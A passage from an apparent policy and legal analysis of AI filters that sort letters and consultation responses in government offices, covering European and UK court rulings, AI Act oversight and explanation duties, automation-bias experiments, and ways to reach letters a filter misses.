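When such a case comes, evidence may be a problem. In the kava-kava case, the court relied on a description of the minister's briefing that both sides accepted, but said it would otherwise have insisted on seeing the briefing itself, because courts often interpret a document differently from an honest witness. For a filter, the equivalent is the summary, label or list that the official had on her screen. The Foreign Office's tool deletes its data after 60 days, but a claimant in England has up to three months to apply for judicial review. Unless the case system keeps a copy, the evidence could disappear before that deadline.

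### The Italian and French rulings on algorithms

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has gone further than the English courts in saying what an authority owes people when software does its work. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. Some were sent to provinces far from home, although lower-ranked teachers got posts nearer to where they wanted to be, and nobody could explain why.

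In judgment no. 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State accepted that automation can suit large, standardised procedures. But it treated the rule inside the software as an administrative rule like any other. The authority must be able to explain the rule in terms that people and judges can understand, including the priorities the system applies and the data it selects as relevant, and a court can review the rule in full. The court also wanted officials to make any discretionary decisions before the program runs.

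Judgment no. 8472, from December of the same year, relaxed the last point by allowing algorithms in discretionary decisions too. It required the process to be knowable and non-discriminatory, and required that a human be able to check, confirm or refute the automated result.

Both cases were about programs that produced the outcome, such as whether a teacher got the post in Sicily. Their reasoning still applies to some of what a filter does, because it covers the selection of relevant data. A keyword list would easily pass the test of knowability, because anyone can read it. BART-large-mnli would have trouble, because although DWP could publish its labels and thresholds, nobody can state the rule by which 406 million parameters turn a letter into a score of 0.82. The requirement that a human be able to refute the result is even harder to meet for letters that stay in the discard pile, because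 no official sees the result. An Italian court could also decide that none of these requirements applies until the authority takes a decision. Italy's AI law of September 2025 makes that argument weaker, because it keeps a person responsible for the procedures in which an authority uses AI as well as for the final measures.

The French Constitutional Council ruled on self-learning algorithms in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. A group of senators had referred to it a law that adapted French data protection rules to the GDPR and widened the cases in which an authority may take individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Council upheld this extension because of the law's safeguards. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm, must reconsider the decision on appeal without relying on the algorithm alone, and may not use sensitive data. It must also control the system well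 enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. The Council concluded from this requirement that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval may not be the sole basis for an individual decision.

This ban covers fewer document filters than it seems to. A language model in use normally doesn't learn from the letters it reads, because its parameters stay fixed until someone replaces them. If the supplier replaces them without telling the authority, the rules have changed without the authority's approval, and the purpose of the French decision seems to apply even though the model hasn't revised itself. But the decision covers only algorithms that are the sole basis of an individual decision. A French ministry whose staff decide from what a filter passes on would argue that the filter is not the basis of any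 decision, and the wording gives that argument some support.

### What authorities owe to consultation responses

Consultations have rules of their own. The four criteria come from *Gunning* (1985), and the UK Supreme Court approved them in *Moseley* (2014):

- the authority consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage;
- it gives enough reasons for people to respond intelligently;
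- it allows them enough time;
- it conscientiously takes the responses into account.

They apply even to consultations the authority was free not to hold. Only the fourth bears directly on filters. In a case that shows how it works, a residents' group gave a councillor at Lambeth Council, in south London, a 53-page presentation against a planned low-traffic neighbourhood. The council passed it to two highways officers. Neither wrote the report on which the council based its decision, and the report did not mention the presentation.

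The High Court (2025) held the decision unlawful. The council had ignored the presentation, which contained accident data and survey results that an earlier letter from residents had lacked. The council's thorough answer to that letter, which dealt with 12 issues, did not make up for this, and neither did the prospect of another consultation once the scheme was running. The court later quashed the scheme. The case involved no software, but the same failure can easily happen with a consultation tool. The authority may receive a document, store it, and even show it to someone, while the people who write the advice never deal with what it says.

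The residents lost on everything else, including their complaints about undelivered letters, leading questions and a drop-in event that the staff abandoned over lunch. The judge repeated that a consultation process is unlawful only if something has gone "clearly and radically wrong". A consultation would probably still be lawful by that standard if the authority's tool misfiled 2% of the responses at random. Two solicitors writing in Local Government Lawyer also doubt that authorities must always consider every reasoned submission, for instance when someone outside the target group of a limited consultation sends one. Even a claimant who proves an omission may get no remedy, because English courts must normally refuse one if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the omission.

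### How the British government tests its consultation tool

Consult, a tool from the British government's Incubator for AI, sorts consultation responses by theme. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record, *Consult*, describes how the tool proposes themes, merges similar ones and rewords them neutrally. Policy staff edit and approve the list. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes, and officials see the totals on a dashboard, where they can also open the original responses.

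The government has published several evaluations of Consult. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and found it generally good at assigning themes (*Consult Evaluation*). The most detailed study, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covers a consultation on DWP's plans to reform disability benefits. In its main phase, reviewers checked 70,738 answers to 17 questions and left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of cases. In an earlier phase, pairs of reviewers looked at the same 17,000 answers and chose identical themes for 65% of them.

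The Incubator also reports F1 scores, which it calculates for each response and then averages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If a reviewer finds themes A and C and Consult finds only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Consult scored 0.816 against a reviewer, and reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concludes from this that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

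That conclusion is too strong for the design, because each reviewer saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed them if necessary. If two reviewers each independently leave 73% of answers unchanged, both will leave the same answer unchanged about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and they will sometimes also match by making the same change. Their agreement with each other therefore tends to be lower than their agreement with Consult, even if the themes are mediocre, because both started from Consult's version. Comparing the tool with people would require reviewers to label the answers without seeing its output.

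Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that in a review of the water industry, agreement was 83% between Consult and human analysts, and 55% between two human teams working manually. Experts spent 22 hours checking the tool's work on more than 50,000 responses. If that was their combined time, they averaged under 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read most of them.

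The DWP evaluation is more informative about what Consult misses. Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so the tool omitted a theme about three times as often as it assigned a wrong one. They marked 4.5% of answers, roughly 3,200, as making a real point that none of the themes covered. The rate was almost identical for disabled and non-disabled respondents. The Incubator takes the low rate as a sign that the list contained all the common themes, and it probably did. But Consult could not choose "none of the above", so without a reviewer, an answer that fits no theme gets a wrong one or none.

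#### The response that only one person sends

The Incubator cares most about whether the ranking of themes stays the same, and themes moved by only half a place on average. It excluded from this check any theme with under 5% of the answers to a question, because it reasoned that rare themes affect the overall interpretation less. On a question with 5,000 answers, the check would leave out a point that 240 people made.

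This is a sensible way to measure opinion, but a consultation is not a vote. Suppose the haulage firm points out that the road charge would apply to the only route lorries can use to deliver oxygen to a hospital. Nobody in the department knew this. Consult assigns the response to "impact on business", a reviewer agrees, and F1 for that response is 1. The minister reads that 12% of respondents mentioned the impact on business. Every step has gone as planned, but the one fact that might have changed the decision has not reached her. If that fact was obviously material, the decision is open to challenge.

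Human coders with the same list of themes would have ticked the same box, but a person would have had to read the response first and might have mentioned the hospital to a colleague. With Consult, that can happen only if somebody opens the response from the dashboard. The government says that officials will always review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them, but this is more a commitment to check the categories than to read the responses.

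The Department for Transport built its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute and Google Cloud. Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the tool has cut consultation analysis from months to hours. According to Computer Weekly, it assigns a theme only if a majority of models agree. Voting removes random errors, but it also removes an unusual reading that only one model detected.

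No reported judgment from 2025 or 2026 appears to deal with AI analysis of a consultation. The tribunal case *Hurfurt* (2026), which Cornerstone Barristers discuss, involved DWP and AI but was about disclosing information. A claimant would probably need a response like the hospital example and proof that nobody who advised the minister had read it. The Lambeth residents could show this because officers said at a meeting that they had not seen the presentation, but someone who typed an answer into an online form has no such meeting.

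## Human oversight when staff see only what the filter passes

DWP, the Foreign Office and the team behind Consult all say that staff review what their tools produce. Such review is one form of human oversight, the arrangements that let a competent person understand, check, override or stop a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight must be deliberate, so somebody has to be given the job and trained for it. By this definition, an official who happens to notice a mislabelled letter does something useful but is not overseeing the filter. The paper judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

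Oversight of a post room can take three forms. An official can review each output, for example by opening a flagged letter and deciding whether it is urgent. A supervisor can monitor the whole system, perhaps by comparing this month's domestic abuse flags with last month's. Someone can also have the authority to change or stop the system, by rewording a label, moving a threshold or going back to manual sorting. These jobs often belong to different people, so an analyst who notices that flags have fallen may have to report it to a manager who can change the model but never sees the letters.

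### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
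- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output, in a particular situation;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An authority must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, so they would not apply to most filters for ministers' mail.

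Some of these powers are hard to use on a filter. An official can override a "not urgent" label only if she knows which letter has it. The duty to suspend applies only when the authority has reason to suspect a problem, and nobody will report a problem with letters that nobody has read. The office also needs staff who can take over the sorting when the filter stops, because a pile of unsorted letters is hardly a safe state.

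The duty to monitor for malfunctions is more promising. A provider whose screen shows only the flagged letters has arguably failed to give overseers what they need to detect letters the filter should have flagged but didn't. But the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for a provider to disagree, and no court has settled the point.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act also divides the work on automation bias unevenly. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the authority decides how many letters each overseer must get through in an hour.

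### Why output review cannot correct omissions

Staff who review only the letters a filter passes cannot correct its omissions, however skilled they are, because they never see the letters it wrongly leaves out.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 letters a month, of which 100 are urgent. Its filter flags 300 letters, including 60 of the urgent ones. A reviewer reads all 300 and makes no mistakes, passing the 60 urgent letters to a specialist team and returning the 240 false alarms to the ordinary queue. Her work raises precision from 20% to 100%, and a manager who checked her decisions would find no errors. But recall is still 60%, because the other 40 urgent letters are among the 9,700 she never saw.

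The recall of the whole procedure is

*R* = *fh* + (1 − *f*)*u*

where *f* is the filter's recall, *h* is the share of flagged urgent letters that the reviewer recognises, and *u* is the share of missed urgent letters that staff find in time some other way. Output review affects only *h*, which is at most 1. A perfect reviewer therefore leaves the filter's recall where it was, and a tired one reduces it. If she recognises 90% of the flagged urgent letters and nobody finds the others, recall falls from 60% to 54%. To improve on 60%, the office has to raise *f*, with a better filter or a lower threshold, or raise *u*, by having people read letters that the filter did not flag.

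The argument is weakest where *u* is high. DWP's case managers answer all messages from people on Universal Credit, flagged or not, so they have a chance to notice what the keyword tool missed. The argument is strongest where staff rarely open the slow queue. The Court of Justice requires individual review of matches in air passenger data, which has the same limit because it protects people the system flags but cannot find those it misses.

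A reviewer can sometimes tell that letters are missing. She may suspect a fault if she gets no letters about domestic abuse for two weeks, or if a flagged letter mentions an earlier one that nobody answered. These clues help staff notice a sudden breakdown, or a missed letter whose sender writes again. But if the filter has missed two urgent letters in five since its first day, staff won't notice the shortfall, because they have never seen the normal number of urgent letters.

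### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from aviation and monitoring tasks. Psychologists call the second an omission error, but it differs from a filter's omission of a message. A case manager who skims an urgent message because it isn't marked red still has the message, so better training might help. The reviewer with 300 letters never received the 40 that the filter withheld, so she would miss them even if she had no automation bias.

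In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice when they have all the relevant information. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. The researchers then used the results to train programs that predicted performance from personal details. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones did not.

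In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if deciding whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair program and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well a person they had chosen performed.

The professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often, but they did not follow either very often. Even when a program graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. But the advice still shifted their choices. Participants who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair program showed no gender preference, and those with the generic program favoured men. The generic program also shifted choices against Italians.

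Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a program, rather than automation bias. They also say that participants overrode the fair program to suit their own preferences. That may be true, but those preferences affected choices about equally in all three groups, so the program did not increase their influence.

The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic program might lead them to discriminate. This warning is close to the awareness required by Article 14 of the Act, but it did not prevent the shift. The warning may have reduced the shift, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison. Conditions for oversight were also better than in a filtered post room, because both applicants were always on the screen.

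*Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested whether people follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm or when it matches a stereotype. Participants assessed teachers and received a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from a person or a program. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this effect of stereotypes, which may therefore depend on how alert officials are to discrimination. If the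 effect occurs in post rooms, an official would be quicker to accept "not urgent" for a sender she already suspects of exaggerating.

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examined disagreements between researchers and models that had sorted the same papers by relevance. In one project, both human screeners overlooked a study directly on their topic, and both models included it. The researchers changed their decision after reading the models' reasons. They caught the mistake because people and models had judged the same papers, so a miss by either side showed up as a disagreement. If only the model reads all the post, staff have not read the letters it discards, so they cannot disagree with those decisions.

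There is less evidence on how officials cope with faulty summaries, which the Home Office removed from its asylum pilot.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most research shows people cannot do what these policies expect. People misjudge when a program is wrong, and explanations can make them trust bad advice more.

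Green's second criticism is that the rules legitimise flawed systems. Authorities and courts accept a tool they would otherwise distrust because a person makes the final decision, and that person then takes the blame for the tool's errors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change any sentence. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation.

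The criticism applies to filters. A minister could truthfully tell Parliament that a trained official checks every flagged letter. In the office with 10,000 letters, that official would check 300 and see none of the letters the filter wrongly failed to flag. Similar assurances are still common. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in American government policy.

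People may defer to automated advice less than Green suggests. The two European studies found no automation bias, and Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a tool's errors. But people who often reject advice may still reject it at the wrong times. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lost money by deciding for themselves, which supports Green on this point.

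*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing enough about what it does), self-control and fitting intentions. A conscientious reviewer of flagged letters may fully meet the last two. But she has no epistemic access to the letters the filter missed, so her power to override it cannot help the people who sent them.

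Others value oversight for more than catching errors. The article *Better together* connects it with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. An official who reads a desperate letter can respond with understanding, even if she classifies letters no better than the model does. This is a good reason to keep people in the post room, but they can respond this way only to letters that the filter passes.

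Green's definition of oversight also limits his conclusion. He means human judgement at the moment a program makes a particular prediction, so his evidence is mainly about output review. He proposes that an agency publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that staff can do the planned oversight, and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. His case is convincing against relying on output review to protect people whose letters the filter missed, but much weaker against supervising the whole system, which his own proposal would require.

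### What would reach the missed letters, and what it would cost

Five changes would extend oversight to the letters the filter misses. The estimates of staff time below are for the office that receives 10,000 letters a month, and they assume that reading a letter takes three minutes.

**Control of categories and thresholds.** Suppose lowering the threshold raises recall from 60% to 80% and the number of flagged letters from 300 to 1,000. Staff then find 20 more urgent letters by reading 700 more letters, which takes 35 hours a month. A manager with a backlog could also raise the threshold until the queue looks manageable, so the office needs to record every change and the reason for it, and measure recall again afterwards. If a supplier sets the threshold, as Microsoft does for the content filter on the Foreign Office's emails, the department has to negotiate for control over it.

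**Access to originals** helps most with summaries, because the reader knows which file to open. But the time saved in the asylum pilot would disappear if caseworkers read the full transcript in one case out of three. Opening originals also shows staff personal details that redaction would have hidden. Access alone achieves little for a discard pile, because staff who are allowed to open 9,700 letters still don't know which 40 are urgent.

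The office could add a random sample of discarded letters to the reviewer's queue. It would leave them unmarked, because a reviewer who knew they had been discarded would probably expect to find nothing and skim them. This is an inefficient way to rescue individual letters. Staff would have to read about 240 discarded letters to find one urgent one, so adding 100 a month would take five hours a month and find one every two or three months. The main benefit is that a single find can expose a fault that affects many senders. Sampling only letters that scored just below the threshold would probably find more urgent ones, but it would miss those to which the filter gives very low scores.

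Letters from doctors, refuges and people already recorded as at risk could bypass the filter and go straight to an official. So could a second letter from anyone who has written in the past month, which would help someone whose writing the model misjudges every time. If 500 letters a month qualified, reading them would take 25 hours. Frequent correspondents would take up much of that time, and people with a doctor or adviser to write for them would have an advantage. The office would also have to keep a sensitive list of people at risk.

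Reading the original 300 flagged letters takes 15 hours a month. Adding the lower threshold, the random letters and the unfiltered route brings the total to 80 hours, ignoring any overlap. That is more than five times as long as output review takes, but less than a sixth of the 500 hours needed to read everything. Few offices will find 80 hours easily, but a trained official with only 15 cannot exercise their authority over the filter in practice. The "necessary support" in Article 26 should therefore include enough time.

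How an office organises this time also matters. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's job an overlooked part of the problem. In a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. That risk is greater with a discard pile, because people don't complain about a letter if they don't know the office failed to read it. One named person should therefore be responsible for the pile.

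## Notice, reasons and the right to contest

The person best placed to notice that an office has overlooked a letter is usually the one who wrote it. She knows what is on page two, and she knows that nobody has called. Whether she can act on this depends on four things, which laws and policies often lump together as transparency:

- general notice, which tells the public that a filter exists;
- individual notice, which tells her that the filter acted on her letter, and what it did;
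- an explanation of why it did so;
- a remedy, such as having an official read the letter.

A sender generally needs individual notice to contest an omission. A refusal letter gives that notice automatically, but the claimant whose letter about her violent husband got the label "change of address" receives at most a confirmation of her new address. If she found the filter on a public register, she would learn that a program sorts everyone's post, but she would have no reason to think it had mishandled hers. She would therefore not ask for an explanation or a remedy.

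A promised response time is a cheaper substitute for some letters. If an office promises an answer within five working days and normally keeps its promise, someone who has heard nothing by the sixth day has reason to suspect a problem. This does not work in an office with an unpredictable backlog, or for documents that nobody expects an answer to, such as extra medical evidence or a consultation response.

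Few laws require an authority to tell people individually about a filter. The GDPR requires it to tell them about solely automated decisions, but an authority that regards its filter as mere preparation will say it has made none. Article 26 of the AI Act comes closer. An authority that uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell them that they are subject to it. This duty does not cover exempt or unlisted filters, and a standard sentence on the claim form would probably satisfy it.

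### Whitemail and the public registers

Even general notice can come late. According to documents the Guardian obtained, DWP had been piloting Whitemail since at least 2023 and did not tell claimants about it. Booth reported on the tool on 27 January 2025. By then the department had shelved at least half a dozen other AI prototypes, according to The Independent, but Whitemail was still in use. DWP published the tool's entry in the British register ten months after Booth's report.

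A claimant who finds the entry can learn which model reads her post, but not whom to ask about it. DWP put "N/A" in the fields for a website, a contact email and appeals. It says it offers no appeal because the tool does not affect benefit awards, but that reason does not help a claimant who complains that her letter waited nine days.

The British register covers central government departments and some other national bodies, which must publish entries under government policy, not statute. The Dutch government opened its register in December 2022, initially as a voluntary scheme, and both ministries and municipalities use it. Including municipalities is useful because they run social assistance, so they receive many letters from people in trouble. The Dutch form also asks for contact details and the legal basis. British entries can be more technical, and without them the public would know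 little about the models and test results at DWP and the Foreign Office.

Both registers describe systems, so a sender cannot use either one to find out what happened to her letter. Their most likely readers are journalists, researchers and advice organisations, who can use an entry to ask better questions. An entry that appears two years into a pilot is much less useful to them.

### The SyRI judgment

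In 2020, the Dutch government lost a court case over the secrecy of SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system for detecting benefit, tax and labour fraud (The Hague District Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their files for a joint project. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, debts, education and health insurance.

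A foundation that handles data for municipalities first replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then compared the files with a risk model, which gave points for each warning sign and more for rarer ones. Cases that reached a fixed cut-off became potential hits, and the foundation restored their identities. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then chose which people deserved a "risk report", meaning they were worth investigating. A report could stay in a register for two years.

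The law did not require anyone to tell these people. The minister had to announce each project in the Government Gazette. A person could ask whether the register contained a report about them, but they would first have to suspect that it did. The government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts.

Several civil society organisations and two writers sued, and a trade union federation joined them. The state said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing data and did not learn by itself. The state refused to disclose the model or its warning signs, because people could then adjust their behaviour. The court found that it could not check the state's description.

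The judges agreed that fraud was a serious problem, that the state should use new methods against it, and that there was a pressing need for a measure of this kind. But they held that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention.

The lack of transparency was a major reason for this finding. Nobody outside the government could verify how the model worked, so it was hard to see how someone could defend themselves against a risk report. The system might also link fraud to poverty or an immigration background, and the court could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this. The inspectorate's analysts did check for false positives and false negatives, but the court considered this insufficient because how they made the final selection was not public either. The same objection could apply to an authority that relies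 on staff to review its filter but does not publish how they do it.

The court also ruled against SyRI because the system could combine a very large amount of data and because no independent body reviewed a whole project beforehand. It considered these faults together with the secrecy, so the judgment does not establish that secrecy alone would have been enough for the same ruling.

The court also held that the state owed transparency to people whose data had produced no risk report, even though it had to destroy their data within weeks. They are the closest parallel in the case to people whom a triage model passes over. People whom a vulnerability scanner does not flag have a stronger reason to want to know, because they may go without help, whereas people whom SyRI did not flag escaped an investigation. But a department that sorts letters addressed to it interferes less with private life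 than one that links as many as 17 categories of data about people without having to inform them individually, so a court might demand less justification for a letter filter.

The court found that a risk report significantly affected people, but did not decide whether it was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It also left open whether the law was clear enough to serve as a legal basis, and whether the law breached the rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy. A ruling on effective remedies would have been the most useful to someone whose letter went unread.

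The judges also declined to order disclosure of the risk models, for which a separate administrative procedure existed. They suggested that other legal safeguards might compensate for secrecy but did not specify which. Privacy First, one of the claimants, notes that the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. But it comes from a court of first instance, and other courts do not have to follow it.

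### Who needs which explanation

On 17 May 2017, about three years before the SyRI judgment, the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on the use of AERIUS. Officials relied on this software when granting permits, to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or road would deposit on protected nature areas. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) discusses what the ruling requires of partly automated decisions. The authorities had to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and on their own initiative. Otherwise people could not see how the software reached its results, and so could not effectively challenge them.

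The ruling helps with filters because it did not depend on the absence of a human. In a post room, the choices would include the categories and thresholds, the data would include the test letters, and one assumption would be that a letter without recognised signs of vulnerability can wait. But the people in the AERIUS case knew about the permits they were contesting. Publishing the assumptions would not tell the claimant that her letter was one of those left waiting.

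#### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what explanation an individual is owed. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. When CK asked the credit agency for an explanation, it said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

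The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, even if the calculation was complex. The explanation had to be understandable, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. For a profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

An agency that considers some of the information explaining an automated decision a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria could not adopt a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A department in the EU that made automated decisions therefore could not refuse every explanation because its supplier regards the prompts as confidential.

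This right to an explanation applies only to decisions covered by Article 22. But the Court of Justice of the European Union also pointed out that CK could obtain the actual credit profile through the ordinary right of access to personal data, which includes data an organisation generated itself. By the same reasoning, a sender should be able to request a label or score a department linked to her letter, even if the filter made no decision. This right of access is the closest thing in the GDPR to individual notice.

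This route is slow because she has to think to ask, and the authority normally has a month to reply. The data may also be gone. DWP, for instance, deletes the data used to classify a letter, and only the model's output reaches staff. If the scanner found no sign of vulnerability, there may be no stored score to disclose.

#### The source code of BOSCO

In Spain, an organisation wanted to examine the whole of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026) says the discount was meant for 5 million households and that all existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. An electricity supplier enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns that the applicant qualifies, that she doesn't, or that it could not check. It gives a reason only when it could not check.

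Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, requested the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results, but not the code, and two courts upheld that decision. The ministry's evidence included a warning that attackers could use its computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025 (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*). It held that the ministry's description of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because people needed the code to check whether the program followed the law. An error in an automatic program also affects everyone in the same position. The court accepted that disclosure could create security risks, but found that the ministry had not shown any that were specific enough. Outside scrutiny could also help find weaknesses early.

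Civio (2025) says the ruling now applies to any program public authorities use that affects citizens. This somewhat overstates the ruling, because the Tribunal Supremo said that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and it weighed the circumstances of the program in the case. Although Civio won, it still did not have the code at the end of 2025.

The Spanish ruling requires the government to give code to Civio, which wanted to check a program on behalf of millions of people. This does not conflict with the EU ruling that a formula was inadequate for CK, who needed to understand one result.

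Source code would reveal less about a language model than about BOSCO. The parameters of the model behind Whitemail are already public, and nobody can read a sorting rule in them. The department chose the prompts or label sentences, the thresholds and the redaction rules, and these would be a closer equivalent of BOSCO's code. But nobody could check them against legal conditions, as they could with BOSCO's code, because no statute defines which words make a letter urgent.

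### What an explanation of a label could contain

DWP says its Vulnerability Scanner provides a "rationale" for each person it identifies. The rationale appears to be one of the eight headings, such as suicide or domestic abuse. Staff can learn from a heading what kind of help someone may need, but not what in the letter led to the flag. The scanner gives no rationale for people it does not flag.

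The simplest useful explanation would be a record of what happened to the letter. It would contain the text the model received after character recognition and redaction, the label sentences, the scores, the threshold and the queue. The claimant could then see that character recognition had changed "hit" to "hat", or that redaction had removed the sentence about her husband. She could spot errors like these without knowing how the model works, because they occur before the model receives the text.

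The department could also rerun the model on the letter with one change. Suppose the claimant's score for domestic abuse was 0.82 and the threshold was 0.85. If correcting the misread word raises the score to 0.91, the misreading explains why the scanner did not flag her. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of comparison for credit profiles. The comparison is harder with letters, because a page can be reworded in countless ways, whereas an income is a single number. A department could choose a change that makes the sender look careless, such as adding the words "domestic abuse". It would also have to use the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

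A newer model can write its own explanation, as GPT-4.1 does when it marks an email to the Foreign Office as needing no response. It also cites a passage, which an official can check against the email. But the model generates the stated reasons too, and they can sound convincing without describing what produced the answer. CK's case shows the risk of relying on a stated explanation, since the agency's account of equal weighting did not match the result. An official can partly test the model's explanation by removing the cited passage and running the email again. If the answer stays the same, the passage was probably not decisive.

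Methods for explaining a model's output can show why a letter scored 0.82, but not why a letter with that score should wait. A manager chose the threshold for flagging letters, perhaps because the team can read only 300 flagged letters a month. An honest explanation would include that reason, which the sender can dispute without technical knowledge.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation whether or not a decision was solely automated. It applies when an authority or company bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

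Article 86 of the EU AI Act could help someone if an official refused her benefit claim after a program assessed her eligibility. The office might reply that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply because an official made the decision. Under Article 86, it would still have to explain the program's role.

The article does much less for someone whose letter went unread, mainly because it requires a decision and the office may say that it has not made one yet. If a program ranks her claim last and the office eventually pays in full, the harm comes from the delay, not the payment. She could argue that ranking her last was a decision with a significant effect, but the article's wording does not clearly support her.

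Article 86 also leaves out exempt and unlisted systems. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, this would generally exclude a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, even if the summary omitted the crucial page. It would also exclude most filters for ministers' mail and consultations. Where the article applies, people receive an explanation only if they ask for one, and they do not get a new hearing. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it.

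The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the article, like the registration duty, has little practical effect until the classification rules apply in December 2027.

### Remedies for a letter nobody has read

#### A receipt

An office could answer each letter with a short receipt giving the date it arrived, a reference number and a statement that a program had sorted it. The receipt would show whether a member of staff had read the letter and, if not, when somebody was likely to. It would give a telephone number for anyone who was in danger, had no money for food or faced a deadline before then. The claimant who fled her husband could call on the second day instead of waiting until the ninth.

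DWP already has part of what this requires, because each scanned document has a unique number that staff can trace to the claimant's record. The Foreign Office could add the information to an automatic reply at little cost, but paper receipts would be more expensive. If DWP posted one for each of its 25,000 documents a day at an assumed £1 each, it would spend over £6 million in a year of 250 working days. Text messages and online accounts would be cheaper, but would not reach some people who write by hand.

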